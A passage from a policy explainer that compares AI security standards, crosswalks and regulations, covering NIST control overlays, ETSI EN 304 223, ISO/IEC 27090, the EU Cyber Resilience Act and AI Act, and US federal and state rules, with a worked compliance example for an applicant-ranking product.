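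The two controls that matter most for a model's origin, SR-04 (provenance) and SR-11 (component authenticity), appear only in a list of 48 further candidates, with no guidance. To be useful for models, SR-04 would have to cover base models and training data, including data of unknown origin, and SR-11 would have to specify which signatures to check.

### The moderate baseline

US federal agencies rate each system by how much harm a security failure could do. For systems rated moderate, where the harm could be serious, NIST publishes a standard set of controls called the moderate baseline. The overlay assumes that every AI system is rated moderate and that the organisation has already put the baseline in place.

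NIST keeps the overlay short by leaving out controls it assumes the organisation already has, such as those for passwords and backups. Five of the 11 worked examples, including AC-06 and RA-05, are already in the baseline, so the overlay only explains how to apply them to AI. The other six are additions to the baseline, and some strengthen a basic control that the overlay leaves out.

The assumption suits a large bank better than a credit union with 40 employees. If the credit union followed only the overlay, it might monitor its model for theft while an old administrator password still gave access to the server. A system whose failure could be catastrophic, on the other hand, needs stronger protection than the baseline provides. NIST says it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives. One alternative would be to list the baseline controls each AI control depends on, so that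 a small organisation could see what to do first.

### A new name for the overlays

NIST planned to publish the first drafts of the series by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and the final versions in 2027. In early December 2026, the newest text on the project's page was still the January outline.

On 20 October, NIST renamed its "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" as "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change its earlier publications, so the overlays page uses the new name and the outline uses the old one. Likewise, the draft Cyber AI Profile is on a page headed "Cyber SI Profile".

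The renaming changes no control, and the overlays cover the same systems as before, but it makes the documents harder to search and compare. In SP 800-53, SI already stands for System and Information Integrity, the family that includes SI-07 on checking software for unauthorised changes. An "SI control" could now mean a control from that family or one for an AI system. A person can usually tell which is meant from the context, but search results may mix the two. European and international standards still use "AI", so anyone matching them with new US documents has to treat the two terms as equivalent. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) had listed the need for consistent AI terms among the main themes of the January discussions.

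### A new standard with older roots

ETSI, a European standards body, instead published a separate standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design through development, deployment and maintenance to end of life. Conforming to it doesn't require applying any other standard, because all its references are for information only.

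The ETSI standard builds on earlier guidance. In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in other countries. The UK government built on these guidelines in a voluntary code of practice, published in January 2025. ETSI issued its version of the code as a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December. Seven of the standard's 13 principles cite the 2023 guidelines, and one definition still refers to "the voluntary Code" without explaining the term.

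ETSI separates requirements, which use "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". All six provisions of Principle 7, on the supply chain, are requirements:

- Developers and system operators follow secure software supply-chain processes.
- An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model justifies the choice in writing.
- In that case, developers and operators also assess the risk and put safeguards in place.
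- The operator shares this documentation with the system's users in an accessible form.
- Developers and operators repeat evaluations on released models that they intend to use.
- Operators tell users before they update a model.

For the assistant, the software firm is a developer because it adapts the model, and the bank is a system operator. If the base model's card has little information about its training data, the bank would have to explain to its customers why it chose that model. This would happen often, since most model cards on Hugging Face omit the training data. The requirement might lead banks to choose better-documented models, but it might also produce boilerplate that customers don't read.

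Some duties also depend on another organization's cooperation. The bank must tell customers before it updates a model. But if a provider hosts the model, the provider only "should" help the bank prepare for changes, for instance with early access and named versions. It is required to notify the bank only of security updates. The bank could therefore fail to meet its own requirement because of a change it did not know about, unless its contract requires the provider to give notice of other changes.

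The standard requires less than a reader would expect from its references. Principle 7 cites CISA's work on SBOMs, but no provision requires an SBOM. Principle 8 requires developers to publish hashes so that recipients can verify a component's authenticity, but it does not require signatures, which are harder to fake.

### Three ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner IEC have separate standards for managing security, managing AI and dealing with attacks on AI:

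| Standard | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements | How an organisation manages information security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements | How an organisation manages its development and use of AI |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Attacks specific to AI, their consequences, and ways to detect and limit them |

Auditors can certify an organisation against the first two. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working process for finding and managing risks, but not that a particular model is sound. A supplier's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might cover only its offices and servers, so the bank should ask what it covers.

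The third standard, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October and deals with such attacks directly. According to IsecT's guide to the standard, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, prompt injection and model theft, and gives each about a page on what it is, what it could do and how to respond.

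ISO/IEC 27090 also relies on older standards: ISO/IEC 22989 and 5338 for the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and 42001 for detecting and limiting threats. ETSI also refers to 22989 for the life cycle stages, and explains which of its own phases belong to each. An organisation that already plans its work around those stages can therefore place both sets of advice in the same plan.

IsecT criticises the new standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. The standard might therefore help the bank if someone poisoned the assistant, but not much if the assistant quoted an old overdraft fee because nobody had updated a document.

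### Following one requirement through the documents

A crosswalk should let readers look up a requirement in one document and find its counterpart in another. NIST runs a public catalogue of such matches, called Online Informative References, in a standard format that people and software can use. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains how to make them. The method includes stating how two items are related, such as whether they are equivalent or one only supports the other. Many published lists pair the codes without stating this relationship.

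The difference matters when the software firm has to verify a model it has acquired. In the AI profile of the SSDF, this is task PW.4.4, which includes scanning and thoroughly testing the model before use. The closest items elsewhere are:

| Document | Closest items | What they cover | Fit with PW.4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Provisions 5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-3 and 5.2.4-1.2 | Assessing outside components, repeating evaluations, publishing hashes | Partial: no explicit duty to scan the model |
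| Draft Cyber AI Profile | ID.RA-09 | Checking authenticity and integrity before acquisition and use | Partial: no AI-specific advice on testing behaviour |
| SP 800-53 | RA-05, SI-07, SR-04 and SR-11 | Scanning, integrity, provenance and authenticity | Good in combination, but no single control is enough |

No row contains an equivalent. A supplier that meets ID.RA-09 might have checked the signature on a model without testing how the model behaves. SR-11 alone is an even looser match, because NIST wrote it mainly to keep out counterfeit parts, and a model that its genuine producer trained on poisoned data is not counterfeit.

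The documents also group controls differently. The draft Cyber AI Profile lists 11 SP 800-53 controls beside ID.RA-09, including SI-07 (integrity) and SR-11 (authenticity) but not SR-04 (provenance). The overlay outline includes all three as candidates. A bank that relied on the profile's list could check that a model was unaltered and genuine but forget to check where it came from.

References go out of date too. Booth and colleagues link the tasks in their AI profile to version 1.1 of OWASP's top ten risks for language models, from 2023. For PO.1.3, on telling suppliers what the organisation requires, they cite "LLM05-1", the first countermeasure for the fifth risk, supply-chain vulnerabilities. OWASP has since reordered its list, and LLM05 now covers handling a model's output. The draft Cyber AI Profile cites the supply chain by its new number, LLM03, which was training-data poisoning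 in version 1.1.

A tool that compared only the codes would therefore miss that both NIST documents refer to the same risk, and it might match a reference to poisoned data in one with a reference to suppliers in the other. Booth and colleagues name the version they used, so a careful reader can sort this out. But they name it in the introduction to the table, not beside each code, so it is easily lost when someone copies a row into a spreadsheet.

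A crosswalk between the AI profile and P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply-chain risk, contains another odd match. It pairs the three PW.3 tasks with "Security-related contract terms", although in the AI profile those tasks are about checking training data. PW.3 was about third-party software in the first edition of the SSDF, and NIST later reused the number, so someone probably carried over an old pairing. A firm that relied on this crosswalk could mistakenly believe that signing a contract met the requirement to check its training data.

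### Chains of matches

Ten documents have 45 possible pairs:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

Matching every pair among ten documents means maintaining 45 crosswalks. Only nine are needed if the other documents are all matched to a central one, such as the CSF or SP 800-53, which is a good reason to have a shared reference point. ISO and IEC contributed to one in February 2026 with *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework*.

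The price is that most comparisons now need two steps. Suppose that 80% of the matches in each crosswalk are sound and that the errors are independent. The share of two-step matches in which both steps are sound is then:

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

Following two partial matches in a row can lead to the wrong requirement, even if each match is sound. For example, PW.4.4, which covers testing a model for backdoors, overlaps with ID.RA-09, which the draft Cyber AI Profile links to SR-11, a control for keeping out counterfeits. The bank can use a crosswalk to find the right page of an unfamiliar standard, but it should read that page before accepting the match as proof that a supplier meets a requirement.

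### Reuse, repetition and delay

Building on existing standards makes most sense where an organisation already has a working procedure. If the bank scans its servers every month under RA-05, the overlay adds a scan after each significant change to a model. The bank edits one line of its procedure, and the auditor who already checks RA-05 can check the new line too. A separate AI standard might lead to a second procedure under another manager, with gaps between the two. A busy security team also benefits from learning that an outcome needs no special AI work.

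Repetition is the main drawback. A software firm with customers in the US and Europe could face questions about its training data based on the AI profile of the SSDF, the Cyber AI Profile, EN 304 223 and the eight-country guidance on AI supply chains. The questions would differ just enough to need separate answers. Good crosswalks would reduce this work, but loose ones encourage the firm to reuse an answer that doesn't quite fit.

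Agreement between guidance documents can also look like independent confirmation when they draw on the same sources. Booth and colleagues used SP 800-53 as a source for their AI profile, and NIST now plans to use that profile as a source for its overlays on SP 800-53. ETSI and Megas and colleagues both cite OWASP's AI Exchange and NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Sharing sources is legitimate and helps keep the advice consistent, but a safeguard that appears in four documents may rest on the judgement of one group that the other three cite. Experiments provide better evidence, such as the tests of how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor.

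Writing a new standard avoids some of the awkward fits, but reaching agreement takes time. The ISO and IEC committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022 and published it four years later. *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post written while the standard was in its final stages, attributes ISO's slowness to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. ETSI needed only eight months to turn its technical specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, partly because it started from a finished text. However, the new standard kept the specification's ageing references. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although a 2025 edition was available, and both a 2022 draft and the final version of NIST's AI risk framework.

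Participants in NIST's January workshop wanted the Cyber AI Profile to avoid details that would soon go out of date, but they also wanted practical help for small organisations, which usually requires details. NIST could meet both requests by keeping the outcomes in a stable document and the examples and references in a file that it updates separately. It already plans to release the finished overlays as data as well as text. If every reference in that data included its edition and date, the bank's tools could flag an outdated OWASP code before anyone relied on it.

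## Which of these standards are legally binding?

A crosswalk can show the bank's software firm where two standards overlap, but not whether the firm has to follow either of them. NIST and ETSI cannot fine anyone for ignoring their documents. A voluntary standard gains legal force in one of four ways:

- A law requires companies to follow it, or accepts it as a way to comply.
- A government buys only from suppliers that follow it.
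- A contract includes it. If the firm promises the bank to carry out task PW.4.4 of NIST's AI profile and then skips it, the bank can sue.
- A court uses it to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

Courts do not always accept common practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tugs that had lost their barges in a storm unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A court could similarly decide that a company should have refused pickle files even if its competitors accepted them. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product was defective.

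### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) in October 2024. It turns many familiar security practices into law for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that sells such a product in the EU must:

- assess its security risks and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities
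- take due care that components from others, including free ones, do not make it insecure
- draw up a machine-readable SBOM
- fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge
- keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time
- tell whoever maintains a component about any flaw it finds there, and share its fix if it has written one

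Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Every company with a turnover of up to €600 million therefore faces the same €15 million maximum, though authorities have to take a company's size into account when setting a fine.

The SBOM that the CRA requires can be much shorter than the one CISA recommends, because it has to cover only the "top-level dependencies". The manufacturer does not have to give it to customers, but authorities can demand it. The European Commission may later specify its format and contents.

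It is also unclear whether the SBOM has to list a model. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) quote the act's definition of software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". A manufacturer could argue that weights are numbers, not code, and leave them out. It would still have to protect the weights, because the CRA requires products to protect stored data against unauthorised changes. The act may therefore support hashing and signing weights more strongly than listing them.

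The rules on updates also fit models awkwardly. Manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. That is hard with retrained weights, which may fix a flaw and change the model's other answers at the same time. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The draft of SSDF 1.2 only calls such user control preferable.

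### Reporting since September 2026

One part of the CRA already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. They submit these reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
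|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other safeguard becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, this duty covers products that were on sale before the CRA and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them, but manufacturers need not search their old products for problems.

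An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code. Tampered weights that made an assistant reveal customers' files would qualify, but unfairly giving worse advice to customers who write in imperfect English probably would not.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. If an attacker uses it to steal data, the manufacturer may have to report an exploited vulnerability, even though no complete fix exists. The deadline for the final report runs from when any "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, and a new filter or a restriction on the assistant's tools could count as one.

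### Hosted models and free models

The Commission's guidance on the CRA, published on 27 July 2026, is not legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the act covers a software product if users can run it on their own systems. Software that runs remotely usually falls outside the act, so a bank's assistant that customers reach only through a website probably does too.

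The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the processing or is responsible for it. If a phone app sends questions to the manufacturer's own model, the CRA would therefore cover that model. It is less clear whether the CRA would cover the model if the app relies on a general-purpose one that another company developed for thousands of customers. Orrick reports that later guidance from the Commission may address how the CRA and the EU's AI Act fit together.

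The CRA is lenient towards free and open-source software. Someone who publishes it without charging or otherwise making money from it does not count as a manufacturer. Organisations that support such projects, called stewards, have lighter duties and face no fines. But software only counts as free and open-source if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models come without their training code, and some have licences that restrict their use, so they may not qualify.

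A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is responsible for that product. Orrick notes that the company does not have to make each open-source component comply with the CRA separately. It must still handle vulnerabilities in those components throughout the support period. For products within the act's scope, this partly solves the problem of free models whose producers have no duty to fix them.

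### The AI Act's security duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing whether a person is creditworthy. A bank's lending model would often count as high-risk, while an assistant that looks up balances probably would not.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It names attacks that the general requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) do not mention, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must take measures against these "where appropriate". The article does not specify how many poisoned documents a filter must catch or which backdoor scanners are adequate.

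*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

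Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, except those supplying general-purpose models. The Omnibus also allows fines for breaching this duty, but it does not explain how a small company should get a written agreement from a model producer it has never dealt with.

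Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Providers can use a code of practice to show how they comply, but the European Union points out that following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

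### How one law can count for another

A high-risk AI system may fall under both acts. To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of the CRA treats the system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

1. The product meets the CRA's security requirements.
2. The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

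The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. A company could satisfy the first two conditions with good passwords, encryption and timely updates, but under the third it must still address poisoning if that is a relevant risk. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the company must separately show that the system is accurate and robust. Meeting Article 15 does not, in turn, prove compliance with the CRA.

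The company can at least combine the paperwork. It may keep one set of technical documents and sign one declaration for both acts.

Harmonised standards are meant to make compliance more predictable. The Commission asks a European standards body to write one, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities then presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they must explain why it is sufficient.

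A European standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission publishes a reference to it under the relevant law. Without such a reference, ETSI's EN 304 223 may be useful evidence of good practice, but the "EN" in its name does not create that presumption.

Late standards were a main reason for the Omnibus, because the European Union found that their absence had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and certain product-safety laws together. The CRA is not one of those laws, so companies subject to both acts may still have to combine separate standards themselves.

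### The rise and fall of federal attestation

The US government gave the SSDF force through purchasing when OMB began requiring attestations from federal contractors in 2022. CISA wrote a standard version, the "Common Form", and agencies across the government began using the process in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

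President Biden also wanted the requirement in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases. That would have made it harder to remove. The Trump administration dropped this plan before it ended the attestation policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

OMB rescinded the policy on 23 January 2026, arguing that the requirement had kept agencies from developing rules suited to their own risks and had ignored insecure hardware. The form remains available but optional (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). An agency can still bind a supplier by putting the form or an SBOM requirement in its contract.

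This history concerns ordinary software more than AI models. OMB's new memorandum refers agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices" but does not name NIST's AI profile. An agency that wants a supplier to protect model weights or check training data should therefore cite the profile and specify the tasks it expects the supplier to perform.

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing standards such as NIST's. The framework must address risks such as data poisoning and model theft. It becomes binding on contractors through the department's purchasing rules and their contracts.

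Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are not statutes, but a company that publicly and falsely claims to keep them could face a complaint for deceiving customers.

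### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards, and how it secures unreleased model weights against theft and unauthorised changes. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

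SB 53 does not require developers to adopt a specific standard. But if a developer writes in its framework that it follows a particular NIST practice, the developer can be penalised for not following it. The law can therefore make a voluntary standard binding on a company that chose it, which also gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

SB 53's rule on securing weights covers only "unreleased" weights, although Booth and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity of published weights too.

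New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer kept its commitments, which customers cannot do from the published framework alone.

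### One product in two markets

Suppose a company with annual sales of €40 million makes a program that ranks job applicants. Customers in Germany and the US install it on their own computers. The program contains an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which the company fine-tuned on 20 million tokens. Version 1 has been on sale since spring 2026. Version 2, with a new base model of the same size, will come out in January 2028.

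| Rule | Applies from | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA reporting | 11 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change | Yes |
| Other CRA duties, including the SBOM and updates | 11 December 2027 | Only after a substantial modification | Yes |
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No | No |
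| SSDF attestation or an SBOM for a US agency | Date in the contract | If the agency asks | If the agency asks |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | 2026 and 2027 | No | No |

A rough calculation shows why the rules on systemic risk do not apply. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token. If the base model's producer used 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³

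This is about 7% of the AI Act's threshold. Fine-tuning does not make the company the provider of a new general-purpose model either. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that generally happens only when a modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company fine-tunes on 20 million tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the original training, so it uses about one part in 750,000 of that compute.

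Version 2 needs the most preparation. The company has to document its training data and get information about the base model, which may be difficult if that model's producer does not answer questions. It also has to plan for at least five years of support, until January 2033, unless customers are likely to stop using the program sooner. The producer may abandon the base model before then, so the company should keep its fine-tuning data and be ready to switch to another base model.

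If the company offered the program only through a website, most of the CRA would probably no longer apply, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would still apply. In the US, this version might not be subject to any specific federal security rule unless a customer's contract added one. The company would still have to consider what a court would regard as reasonable care.

### Should these standards be compulsory?

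The main argument against a uniform mandate, made by OMB, is that suppliers spend money proving compliance that they could have spent on security. Agencies also face different risks, and one form cannot cover them all. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the new policy as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach.

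The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomed changes that make routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate compliance work. A producer might delay correcting a fault if every retrained model needed a full new assessment. The Commission's guidance makes such delays less likely by treating an update as a substantial modification only if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its risks or affects its compliance.

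Supporters of mandates reply that voluntary rules leave too much to the buyer. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* criticises the withdrawal and calls it odd that OMB still endorses the resources created under the old policy. Morrison Foerster expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for sellers, which may have to satisfy each agency separately. A credit union with 40 employees gains even more from a mandate, because it could never negotiate the CRA's five years of support on its own.

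Requiring signatures on software packages has had mixed results. Maven Central's requirement led to a far larger share of validly signed files than Docker Hub's optional scheme, but also to many invalid signatures that only looked like compliance.

Mandates are easiest to justify where an authority can check the result. It can check whether a manufacturer reported an attack within 24 hours, supplied an SBOM or kept issuing updates, but it cannot reliably test whether a model is free of backdoors. For that part of Article 15, it can ask what the company tested, how, and what the company did to limit the damage from anything the tests missed.
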